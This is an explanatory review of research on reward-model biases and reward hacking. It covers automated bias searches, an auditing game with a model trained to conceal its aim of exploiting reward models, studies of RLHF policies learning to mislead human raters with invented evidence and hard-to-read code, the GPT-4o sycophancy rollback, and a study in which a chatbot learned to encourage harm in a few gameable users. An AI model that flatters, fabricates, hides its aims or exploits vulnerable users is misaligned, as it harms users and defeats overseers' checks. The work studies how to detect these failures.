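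In the safety part of RewardBench 2, apologetic refusals were extremely strongly associated with one verdict (odds ratio 161). This is probably not a bias, because refusing is the correct response to a harmful request. In separate experiments on text classifiers, *UNMASK* edited each pattern out of the text and checked whether the prediction changed. On film reviews, none of the 13 patterns it could test had a significant effect, although all of them predicted the label well. *UNMASK* didn't run this check on RewardBench 2, so the patterns found there describe the benchmark and not what any reward model relies on.

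None of 95 candidates was significant in the part that tests precise instruction-following. Ravuru and Srivastava say they cannot tell whether that part has no surface patterns or has patterns that their true-or-false rules cannot express. Such rules could miss many patterns, since a line of code can count list items but can't easily recognise a patronising tone or a misleading emphasis.

In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) test guesses written in ordinary language directly on a reward model, Skywork-V2-8B, which led RewardBench 2 at the time. A language model reads several answers with their scores and proposes features that the high-scoring ones share. Other models rewrite answers with and without each feature. A feature counts as a bias if it raises the score while Claude Sonnet 4.5, standing in for a human judge, prefers the answer without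 it. The search then generates variations on the best candidates and repeats these steps.

Across 20 topics, 17 candidate biases reached the final test and 10 passed. The strangest was a preference for three spaces between words in answers about politics. The search found it by luck, after a typo in one sampled answer suggested spelling mistakes as a candidate. The reward model gave misspelled answers lower scores, but two rounds of variations led to extra spacing, which it scored higher.

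More worryingly, the search found that on questions about events that never happened, the reward model gave higher scores to answers that included a quotation attributed to an official. Wang and colleagues then tested answers with specific invented details. These details raised the score by 2.5 points on average, but the judge chose the answers containing them only 16 per cent of the time. Because the events were fictitious, the researchers knew that any detail about them was false.

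Some biases appeared only on certain topics. Formatting an answer as a list barely changed the score across a broad mix of questions (+0.02) but raised it by 2.3 points when users asked for a how-to guide.

When the judge is a language model, this search rejects any candidate bias that the judge shares with the reward model. It could easily discard flattery, because LLM judges in Bharadwaj's experiment chose the flattering answer far more often than people did.

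### Adding a behaviour and taking it away

In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a language model two answers, tell it which scored higher, and have it propose behaviours that might explain the difference. A rewriter adds each proposed behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. A proposal passes if the lower score rises and the higher score falls. The researchers then train the language model to prefer the kind of proposal that passes.

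Testing in both directions also partly protects against the side effects that RATE handles with double rewrites. Suppose rewriting alone adds s to any score, and the behaviour adds f. Adding the behaviour then changes the score by s + f, and removing it changes the score by s − f. The first is positive and the second negative only if f is larger than the size of s, so the effect of rewriting alone cannot produce a pass.

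For the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, 43 to 45 per cent of the trained models' guesses passed in both directions, compared with 38 per cent of GPT-4o's. More than half of the guesses failed the test, which is a good reason not to trust an explanation of why an answer scored well just because it is fluent.

From 50 pairs scored by the same reward model, He and colleagues extracted six behaviours that they regard as potential reward hacking. They illustrate each with a change to one plain reply, "You can expect around 70% accuracy":

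| Behaviour | Change to the reply |
|---|---|
| Padding | Repeats the figure in a second sentence |
| Polished, prestigious style | "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%" |
| Mirroring the user's context | First restates the 68 per cent that the user had mentioned |
| Broadening the scope | Brings up precision and recall, which nobody asked about |
| Assertiveness | "should expect" instead of "can expect" |
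| Quantified uncertainty | Adds "roughly 80–90% confidence" in the estimate |

Padding and polish were already suspected biases, and finding them again is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the guessing model's training data included Bharadwaj's edited pairs. Quantified uncertainty is a more interesting finding, because a reader would normally take an explicit confidence level as a sign of care, but here nothing in the user's question supports the figure. A developer who rewarded caveats to counter overconfidence could end up encouraging it.

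He and colleagues also trained reward models on rejected answers rewritten to include these behaviours. RM-Mistral-7B's score on a test of resistance to reward hacking rose from 70.2 to 78.7. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2, so the discovered behaviours account for only about 2.5 points of the gain.

### Looking inside the reward model

Sparse autoencoders can also be applied to a reward model's internal activations instead of to embeddings of the answers. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses them to detect cases where a change that preserves meaning reverses the model's preference. In one example, the reward model preferred the correct date for the signing of the Declaration of Independence, but switched to the wrong date after the researchers added a warning to the correct answer and a sentence calling the wrong one helpful and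 safe. A classifier using the sparse features separated such cases from ordinary ones much better than one using the raw activations.

This detects when a reward model changes its preference, but the classifier learns from examples of each kind of manipulation, so someone has to think of the manipulation first. Open-ended searches of activations have had less success. In the discussion of the LessWrong post *Interpreting preference models w sparse autoencoders*, its author said this approach was unlikely to find spurious features across a large dataset, after failing to find all the features relevant to the reward.

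### Auditing a model that hides its aim

Auditors can also search a finished policy for biases. In 2025 Anthropic ran an auditing game in which four teams of researchers investigated a language model that exploited the biases of reward models and concealed this. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B and published it (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025).

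The researchers first trained the model on synthetic documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate or to answers with needless decimal places. Next they trained it to prefer answers that exploited all but five of these biases. The model began to exploit the other five as well, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models and not just a set of habits. Finally they trained it not to reveal this aim. Before this last stage, an automated interrogator could often get the model to reveal the aim. Afterward it almost never could, even when the researchers told it what to look for.

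However, the model still exploited the biases about as often after learning to conceal them. An earlier version told a user that July has 31.0 days, and anyone who counted decimal places over a thousand answers would notice the pattern. The aim that connects the extra decimals to the chocolate in its recipes stays hidden, and an auditor who doesn't know about that aim has less reason to ask for a recipe.

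Sheshadri and colleagues did find a trace of that connection inside the model. One feature of a sparse autoencoder trained on the original Llama model activated on the words where the new model exploited a bias, whether it was recommending a film or quoting a country's population. But the researchers already knew the biases, and are unsure whether the feature would have helped an auditor who didn't know them.

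It is hard to tell from the original game which kinds of access matter, because human auditors differ in skill and can't play again once they know the answer. Anthropic therefore had AI agents play it repeatedly. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), a single agent solved the game 13 per cent of the time, and often failed because it fixed on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 per cent. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to winning, but outside auditors usually have neither for a commercial model.

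But more access doesn't guarantee a better audit. Anthropic later built AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, and found that tools that provided accurate evidence often didn't improve the auditing agents' results. Some agents underused the tools, and others couldn't work out the right hypothesis from the evidence.

### Estimating what a search missed

The most direct way to measure coverage is to plant biases and count how many a search recovers. Wang and colleagues tested their method with planted biases, and one of Anthropic's agents found seven of ten planted behaviours. Ravuru and Srivastava could run a similar test on biases that were already present in a dataset of online comments, because earlier researchers had labelled eight demographic groups whose mention can mislead a toxicity classifier. Their search recovered six of the eight, missing *male*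 and *female*, while a simpler search based on single words recovered none.

Recovering seven out of ten planted behaviours is encouraging, but somebody had to be able to describe those behaviours well enough to plant them. Anthropic acknowledges that they may not be representative of the behaviours of real models. If biases go undiscovered because they are hard to put into words, the recovery rate in real models will be lower.

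Another way to estimate how many biases remain unfound is to compare two searches of the same data, a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one search finds 10 biases and another finds 12, with 6 in common. The second search found 6 of the first one's 10, or 60 per cent. If it found 60 per cent of all biases, there are about 20 in total. The two searches have found 16 between them, so about four remain. This works only if the searches are independent. Searches that rely on similar language models will tend to find the same biases, which makes the estimate of the remainder too low, and both will miss any bias that neither can express.

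The signal left unexplained also gives a rough limit on undiscovered biases. The sparse features in *What's In My Human Feedback?* miss about a third of what a reward model can predict, though some of that third may be good reasons for preferring an answer. A small remainder would not rule out a serious bias either, because a feature that occurs in one pair in a thousand hardly affects the AUC even if it decides the vote every time, and training can make it common. Small samples also miss rare features. A behaviour present in 1 per cent of pairs has a 60 per cent chance of not appearing in any of the 50 from which He and colleagues drew their six.

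*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces some biases to the language model that developers build the reward model from, so a search of the preference data could miss them entirely. The paper's own search tries every token in the vocabulary as an answer, so it is exhaustive, but only for one-token answers.

For *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva and colleagues wanted to study matters of taste, so they removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding. This is the paper's most consequential gap, because its features can't show how often raters prefer a convincing wrong answer. Keeping those questions might not have helped much, since a sparse autoencoder learns differences that recur, and errors of fact may share nothing except being wrong. Bullet points look alike whatever the subject, but the difference between answering "Reno"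 and answering "Los Angeles" has little in common with the difference between a right and a wrong dose of a medicine.

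## Studies that check raters against known correct answers

With an answer key, an analyst can separate approval of right answers from approval of wrong ones. Suppose a policy answers 50 questions out of 100 correctly, both before and after training. Raters at first approve 40 of its right answers and 20 of its wrong ones. After training, they approve 40 right answers and 30 wrong ones. The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that raters accept as correct, has risen from 40 to 60 per cent. Without the key, an analyst would see only that overall approval rose from 60 to 70 per cent, which looks like progress.

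### Confident tone

People often treat confidence as a sign of knowledge, so a confident tone may help a wrong answer win approval. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested this with five language models, which wrote how-to guides, product descriptions and summaries of news articles. The researchers varied the tone with an instruction hidden from the raters. One version told the model to sound cautious and uncertain, "as if you are unfamiliar with the topic", and another told it to be authoritative and persuasive.

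Paid raters from Prolific then marked whether each answer contained a factual error, with instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked a smaller sample themselves and used their own verdicts as the answer key.

| Instruction to the model | Answers with a factual error, according to raters | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
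| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

(These figures leave out answers that refused the request, which the cautious instruction made much more common.)

The raters' error marks made the assertive answers look the most accurate, but the researchers checked the answers and found that the assertive ones were the least accurate. Even if every error the raters marked was real, they caught little more than half of the errors in the cautious answers, about a fifth in the ordinary ones and less than a tenth in the assertive ones.

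The researchers checked only 300 answers across five kinds of instruction, and the percentages in the table correspond to 6 wrong answers out of 48, 12 out of 59 and 14 out of 57. Chance could produce differences of that size, so the study doesn't establish that telling a model to sound assertive makes it less accurate. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims to get wrong. The researchers knew what they were testing, and they concede that their labels are not strictly unbiased. But the raters marked less than a third as many errors in the assertive answers as in the cautious ones, and nothing in the researchers' check suggests that the assertive answers had fewer errors.

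A separate group of raters scored how assertive each answer sounded, and their scores correlated at 0.68 with overall quality ratings. Hosking and colleagues note that the cause could run either way, since good answers may sound more assertive. A regression on votes can therefore show that raters like confidence, but not that confidence stops them noticing errors.

Asking raters to list errors doesn't solve this, because their general impression of an answer affects what they list. To check that raters were paying attention, the researchers sometimes showed them an answer that a model had written for a different request. The raters correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors in them, even though being off the subject doesn't make an answer's facts less accurate.

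### Short answers and false ones

A rater who approves a false answer may have missed the error, or may have noticed it and cared more about something else. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) compared how much raters penalized factual errors with how much they penalized brevity. They had GPT-4 write 12 answers to each of 40 general questions. The answers were about 50 or 100 words long and contained factual errors, spelling mistakes, bad grammar or no mistakes. The researchers edited answers by hand when GPT-4 had not followed its instructions.

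On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, 377 crowdworkers compared the versions in pairs. Twenty people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries, whom Wu and Aji call experts, judged 200 of the comparisons. GPT-4 also judged them. The researchers turned the choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64 per cent of the time, counting a tie as half a win.

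| Version | Crowdworkers | Experts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 |
| Bad grammar, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 |

Halving the length of a correct answer lowered its rating from crowdworkers by 121 points, while adding about three major errors lowered it by only 66. Going by these ratings, crowdworkers would pick the long answer with errors over the short correct one about 58 per cent of the time. Experts would pick the short correct one about 69 per cent of the time, although this estimate is rough because each version appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons.

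The errors were easy to spot. One answer about coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a mix of flute-playing and yoga. An attentive reader could have objected without an answer key, so the result is better evidence of careless reading than of hidden exploits. The crowdworkers' ratings also stayed close to the starting value of 1,000, as they would if many of the votes were nearly random. Wu and Aji also asked about accuracy separately, but this didn't help much. The crowdworkers rated short answers with several major errors (955) almost the same as short correct ones (963).

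Developers can deal with careless reading by hiring better raters. The claim that approval exploits are invisible is more worrying if it means that a policy learns to get errors past attentive raters. Hosking and colleagues offer only a hint of this. At the same quality rating, Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Command 52B, a Cohere model that had not gone through the same kind of training. The researchers call this result preliminary because the two models differ in many other ways. The automated searches found that some reward models favor assertive wording, but that doesn't establish that training makes people easier to fool.

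### A policy trained on approval and tested on people

Wen and colleagues tested this directly, by having people judge a policy's answers from before and after training.

The question-answering task used QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset with passages of about 5,000 tokens. Each question had two options, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. Several people with no time limit had determined which was correct. The policy, built from Llama-2-7B, picked an option and argued for it. Thirty-five raters, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, then had three minutes to decide which option was right, with the passage in front of them.

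The programming task used problems from the APPS dataset. A program counted as correct if it passed all the unit tests for its problem, 34 on average. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests.

The researchers trained the question-answering policy with two reward models. One was trained on judgments that people had made of similar answers and arguments in an earlier study, and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. No large set of human judgments existed for the programs, so the researchers rewarded the policy for passing the two simplest unit tests. A real product could use a less crude reward, but this one resembles what the raters did, since in a pilot study they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward correlated with a rater's verdict at 0.59, almost as strongly as two raters'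 verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

The raters judged answers to 250 questions for each task and earned more money for correct verdicts. No rater saw the same question twice or knew which policy had produced an answer.

| Setting | Rise in approval (points) | Raters' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from earlier judgments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
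| Questions, reward from Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, reward from two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings, so the extra approval went largely to wrong answers. The error rate covers all of the raters' wrong verdicts, including rejections of correct answers. With the first reward model, it ended up above 50%. The researchers calculated the false positive rate using only questions that both versions of the policy got wrong, so question difficulty was the same for both. The sampling method implies roughly 100 such questions per setting. In a sample that size, chance commonly moves each rate by about five points, too little to explain rises of 18 to 24 points.

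The raters didn't put in less effort either. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes for both versions. When checking programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained policy's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71 and 76 per cent of raters in the two question-answering settings and for nine of the ten programmers.

Wen and colleagues also trained policies with a reward given only for answers that were correct according to the answer key. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than it did with the reward that imitated human approval. This is good evidence that the problem came from what the reward favoured rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

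### How the wrong answers got through

Before reinforcement learning, the policy was bad at defending its mistakes. It invented irrelevant evidence or switched from arguing for one option to arguing for the other. After training, it argued consistently for its conclusion. It quoted real sentences selectively, made up convincing ones, and hid gaps in its causal reasoning. In one case it invented economic statistics about open-access publishing to support a wrong answer, and the rater cited them as a reason for agreeing.

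The trained policy's incorrect programs often passed every test a rater wrote. One such program passed only 26.8 per cent of the official tests. The untrained policy's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3 per cent, but its code was laid out clearly enough for the raters to find the mistake. The trained policy also wrote fewer of the kinds of lines that raters checked first, such as those that might read past the end of a list.

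Software could have detected some of this without an answer key by counting style features. The trained policy's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions (small named pieces that make code easier to follow) and more complicated branching. A developer tracking both could have seen the code becoming harder to read. But complicated code can be correct, so the counts wouldn't have exposed the errors.

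The arguments about passages would have been harder to catch. A program can count quotations and compare each one with the passage, which would expose invented quotations even if nobody knew the right answer. But it would miss genuine sentences quoted out of context, and it couldn't detect a faulty inference by matching text. Sticking to one conclusion would be hard to flag as a tactic because good arguments normally do it too. A regression that controlled for length, lists and tone would have missed most of these tactics.

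Wen and colleagues also trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to recognise incorrect programs. It did little better than guessing on the model trained for approval, although similar probes had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when given a trigger.

### Missing passages and shortened prompts

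The untrained question-answering policy was right about 52 per cent of the time and the trained one about 50 per cent, roughly what guessing between two options would achieve. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found a likely reason in the training code. They had meant to build on the study, and examined the code when their own runs behaved strangely.

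The code cut each passage to about 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length, before the policy saw it. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the shortened passages with the full ones. By its ratings, 86 to 88 per cent no longer contained enough information to settle the question. On most questions, the policy therefore had no way to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to argue well for a guess.

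The reward model received the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but not the passage. It could therefore reward an argument for sounding plausible but couldn't check it against the text. The reward model based on earlier judgments was also trained without the passages. A table in the original paper's appendix lists the inputs without a passage, but the paper doesn't discuss the omission and describes its method as a standard RLHF pipeline.

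The programming task had a milder version of the same fault. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the policy's programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that this limit may have favoured dense code, which raters find harder to read. If so, some of the apparent deception was a result of keeping programs within the limit.

Chandna and colleagues also found a fault that was visible in aggregate data. The question-answering policy that the original team released, which had not yet undergone reinforcement learning, chose option B 88.5 per cent of the time. When Chandna and colleagues trained it with the original code, it settled on a single letter for about 98 per cent of its answers. The original team hadn't known about this. Counting the letters requires no answer key, and the skew would have been a strong sign that the policy was not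 using the passages, even though each argument seemed to be based on careful reading.

### What the critics reran

Chandna and colleagues reran the setting in which the reward came from Arena votes. With the original code, they reproduced the training result, in which the reward rose while accuracy slipped. They then gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage, replacing Llama-2-7B with Llama-3.1-8B to handle the longer inputs. They also rewrote the prompts and had the policy write out its reasoning before choosing an option.

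The policy's accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, which is the opposite of the original finding. An appendix gives 36 to 70 per cent, with no explanation for the difference.

To find out how much the missing text mattered, they went back to the shortened passages and again withheld the passage from the reward model, but kept the new model and prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward hacking, which they define as a rising reward with falling accuracy, did not return. This counts against their summary, in which they attribute all of the reward hacking to the missing text. The new model or the new prompts must have made a difference too, and they didn't test the two separately. The new prompts describe a check that marks each quotation as matching the story or not, which might discourage invented evidence even when the reward model isn't given the story.

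Their definition of reward hacking is also narrower than the original claim. Wen's team found that approval rose while correctness stayed about the same. A policy's wrong answers could become more convincing even if its accuracy stays near chance, and only human raters could establish whether this happened.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so they have no false positive rate for the corrected policy. That rate matters even for the run that reached 72 per cent, because the policy was still wrong on more than a quarter of the questions. Suppose raters had become as easy to fool on those questions as they were in the original experiment, with the false positive rate rising from about 47 to 70 per cent. The wrong answers they accepted would still have fallen from 24 to 20 per cent of all answers, even though each wrong answer would have been harder to catch.

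The researchers also did not correct the other question-answering setting, although they expect it to have the same faults, and they made only small checks on the programs. Each corrected run needed eight high-end graphics processors for about three days, which strained an academic budget.

### The reply, and what remains of the result

According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team considers the limited information part of the study's design, because real raters often can't check a long text either. The team also defends shortened inputs as common in popular training software, but accepts that the largest AI companies may have the computing power to avoid them.

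The defence works better for the reward model than for the policy. A passage of 5,000 tokens is around 3,700 words, far more than anyone can read properly in three minutes, so the human raters must have relied partly on plausibility themselves. But they could search the text for a quotation, and the reward model could not. The critics add that the earlier research the team followed gave its judges other help, including debates between opposing sides and a tool for verifying quotations. Imitating a hurried rater is also no reason to hide the passage from the policy, because a developer who wanted a model to answer questions about a document would give it the document.

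The human measurements still hold despite the bugs. People with money at stake accepted more wrong answers after the policy was trained. But the bugs change the explanation. The question-answering results are now good evidence that training on plausibility makes a policy better at bluffing when it can't find the answer and its reward can't check it. That could happen in ordinary use, since people ask models questions that neither the model nor a rater can settle. The results provide little evidence about a policy that has the information it needs and could earn approval by being right.

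The programming result has held up better. About two-thirds of the problem descriptions reached the policy without being cut off, and the critics would be somewhat surprised if the cut-offs explained most of the effect. But the study had only ten raters, and the rise in their error rates is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). The reward also came from two unit tests chosen to resemble human checking, rather than from a reward model trained on people's choices, as in ordinary RLHF.

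Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead. They dispute that this study is good evidence of how often standard training produces the behaviour, which seems right. There is good evidence that raters miss errors in confident answers, and the experiments by Wen and colleagues make it credible that a policy can learn to exploit such weaknesses without anyone intending it. The evidence that ordinary, correctly implemented training does so is much weaker and rests mainly on the programming task. The failed replication doesn't show that such training is safe either, because it covered only one setting and used no human raters. Repeating the corrected experiment with human raters, and counting how many of the remaining errors they accept, would do more to settle the question than further argument about the original code.

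## Deployed systems: when average user feedback looks good

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because the updated model flattered users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company changed in training, what it checked before the launch, and why it went ahead. This is OpenAI's own account and gives few figures, but it shows which measurements the company relied on.

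### A reward made of thumbs

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals at once. Some reflect whether an answer is correct or safe, and others reflect whether users like it. The weight on each signal affects how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, which was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

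The update also changed how the model used fresher data and memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier conversations). Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks the thumbs data probably made this worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers, as they do in the Arena's votes. The company calls this an early assessment. It doesn't report retraining the model without the thumbs data, so that data is a plausible but unproven cause.

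The updated model did more than pay compliments. It also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

### What OpenAI checked

Before the launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and chat. The results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage with those of other users. The people who tried it seemed to like it.

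The only warning came from the expert testers, who talk to each new model at length before release. Some said the new model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly identified sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and had researchers working on related problems, but none of its pre-launch tests measured sycophancy.

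OpenAI therefore had to weigh favourable numbers against a vague unease. It went with the numbers, which it later called the wrong decision. The newsletter Interconnects is more sympathetic, noting that slightly odd models are common, that it can be very hard to say what is wrong with one, and that relying on such impressions feels risky.

The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

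This flattery was visible in individual answers, and users complained about it within days. OpenAI could also have measured it before the launch, because Sharma and colleagues had published tests for sycophancy in 2023. But OpenAI watched aggregate approval, which the new reward signal also encouraged the model to win. If a policy learns to earn thumbs-up by flattering people, an A/B test that counts thumbs-up will show an improvement.

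Other evidence suggests that users would have kept rating the flattery highly. In a *Science* study of 2,405 people, summarised in The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, participants preferred sycophantic models, although a single exchange with one made them less willing to repair a quarrel. In its first statement on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up given on the spot can't reflect whether a compliment will grate after a week or lead to a decision the user regrets.

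### Sycophancy in later system cards

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B test results look good. Some of the sycophancy test results appear in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports two measurements of sycophancy. In the offline test, OpenAI gave the models a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and could elicit a sycophantic reply. On a scale where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the standard GPT-5 model 0.052 and the slower reasoning model 0.040. In the online test, OpenAI randomly sampled replies from early A/B tests and found that sycophancy was 69 per cent less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users and 75 per cent less common among paying users.

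Both are better evidence than thumbs ratings because they measure flattery directly. The offline result needs some caution because OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the same grader produced the test results, GPT-5 may partly have learned to score well with that grader. The online comparison used real traffic, but it would still miss any flattery the grader fails to detect. OpenAI also gives only the relative fall, so the card doesn't show how common sycophancy was to begin with.

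The 2026 system cards are less informative about sycophancy. Anthropic's June card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" since Sonnet 4.6, with a caveat about "wet blanket" responses, a name that suggests the opposite fault. The overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists the seven most important facts about that model's safety, and sycophancy isn't among them.

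The safety section of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) gives no sycophancy score either, but it reports a test for emotional reliance on the chatbot. A language model plays a user over a long conversation, adapting to the replies, and the score is the share of the chatbot's messages that comply with OpenAI's policies. GPT-5.5 Instant did slightly worse than its predecessor, but the difference was not statistically significant, and a review of replies during online experiments found no increase in undesirable ones.

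The same card handles length much more precisely. Longer answers tend to score higher on HealthBench, a test of health advice, because they have more chances to meet the marking criteria. OpenAI now deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points to shorter answers at the same rate. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), this adjustment reverses the ranking of two models. GPT-5.1 originally scored 64.2 and GPT-5 scored 63.1. But GPT-5.1's answers averaged 4,222 characters, compared with 2,904 for GPT-5. After the adjustment, GPT-5.1 scored 50.9 and GPT-5 scored 57.7.

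Developers' reports of progress on sycophancy also conflict with an outside test, a Stanford study that Vladimir Gubailovsky describes in the Russian magazine TechInsider. The study retested known weaknesses of language models. Nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but three had grown worse, including the tendency to agree with the user. Both findings may be true, since a model can be less sycophantic than its predecessor while sycophancy increases across developers over a longer period.

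### Harm aimed at a few users

The GPT-4o update flattered so many people that the problem came to light within days. A policy could instead exploit only the users who reward it for doing so. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could produce such a policy.

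The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. A second language model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained Llama on both, and repeated the process with new conversations.

In one setting, users described a problem such as gambling, drinking or violent anger to a chatbot acting as a therapist. The researchers made some users "gameable", meaning that they gave good ratings to replies that encouraged the harmful behaviour. The others rewarded sound advice. Each user had a short profile, and the gameable users' profiles included a trait such as being gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

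Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the policy learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while still giving appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. It could read users' profiles, so it could earn high ratings from both groups by treating them differently. In one example of what training on such feedback can produce, a pharmacist with a gambling habit asked about taking medicine from work to sell. The chatbot called the plan clever and explained how to keep anyone from noticing.

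Williams and colleagues then gave their trained models a standard test for toxic language and two sycophancy tests that Sharma's team had published. In one sycophancy test, the user suggests an answer to a quiz question. In the other, the user asks for comments on a poem, an argument or a piece of mathematics, sometimes adding that they wrote it or like it. Scores often didn't change even when every user in training had been gameable. When only 2 per cent had been, the therapy model's scores were indistinguishable from the original model's, so a developer using these tests alone would have approved it.

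Adding ordinary safety data, even as much as three-quarters of the training data, hardly reduced the harm in the therapy setting. It did improve the benchmark scores, which could make the model look safer than it was.

The profiles' hints about gullibility could explain how the policy learned whom to exploit, so the researchers removed those hints and made favourite colour the only difference. Gameable users liked red and the rest liked blue. The policy learned to target gameable users even faster, perhaps because the word "gullible" had prompted it to be careful. In another version, the opening messages were identical and the policy had to infer the type of user from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of those with the others.

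The mistakes in that last version would make the exploit easier to detect, because a policy that can't identify its targets also harms people who will rate it poorly. If gameable users are rare, the policy should also get more reward by behaving well whenever it is unsure whether a user is gameable. The best-hidden harm would therefore fall on people who reveal a lot about themselves. Paid annotators usually reveal nothing to the policy, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many of them share. A chatbot that remembers its users and trains on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings has much more information for targeting individuals.

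The experiment used no real users. Williams and colleagues say that some of the settings are unrealistic and that testing the method on real people would be costly and raise ethical problems. The study shows that a model can learn in training to find and exploit a small group of users whose ratings reward harmful behavior, but not how many such people use a commercial chatbot or whether a developer's other reward signals would outweigh their feedback.

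### Finding the 2 per cent

Suppose a developer compares a new version of a model with the old one, and a careful grader picks the more flattering of two answers. For most users the versions are equally flattering, so the grader picks the new one 50 per cent of the time. For 2 per cent of users it picks the new one 80 per cent of the time. This effect of 30 points moves the overall average by only

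0.02 × 30 = 0.6 points

With n comparisons, the standard error of a share near 50 per cent is about 50/√n percentage points. If the developer notices any shift larger than two standard errors, it takes about 28,000 comparisons for a shift of 0.6 points to reach that threshold (100/√n = 0.6).

If the developer knows which users to examine, it is looking for a shift of 30 points, and 11 comparisons from that group bring the expected shift up to the threshold. A random sample of about 560 comparisons would include that many. At these sample sizes, random variation would still obscure the shift about half the time, but four times as many comparisons would make detection nearly certain.

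The advantage of knowing the group grows as the group shrinks:

| Share of users affected | Shift in the average | Comparisons needed, group unknown | Comparisons needed, group known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 points | 1,100 | 110 |
| 2% | 0.6 points | 28,000 | 560 |
| 0.1% | 0.03 points | 11 million | 11,000 |

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, so the company could easily have collected 28,000 comparisons. But a shift of 0.6 points is hard to interpret at any sample size. A slight grader bias towards the new version's phrasing, for an unrelated reason, could move the average just as far, and more data would not remove that error. If the developer measures thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings instead of flattery, the gameable users raise the average, so the update appears to have made people a little happier.

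A developer that doesn't know the group can search for it. Testing 1,000 groups of users with a threshold of two standard errors would produce about 45 false alarms, but a threshold of about four would make even one false alarm unlikely. The search would then need around 2,300 comparisons in total, still far fewer than 28,000. It succeeds only if the right group is among the 1,000, and few analysts would think to include people who like red.

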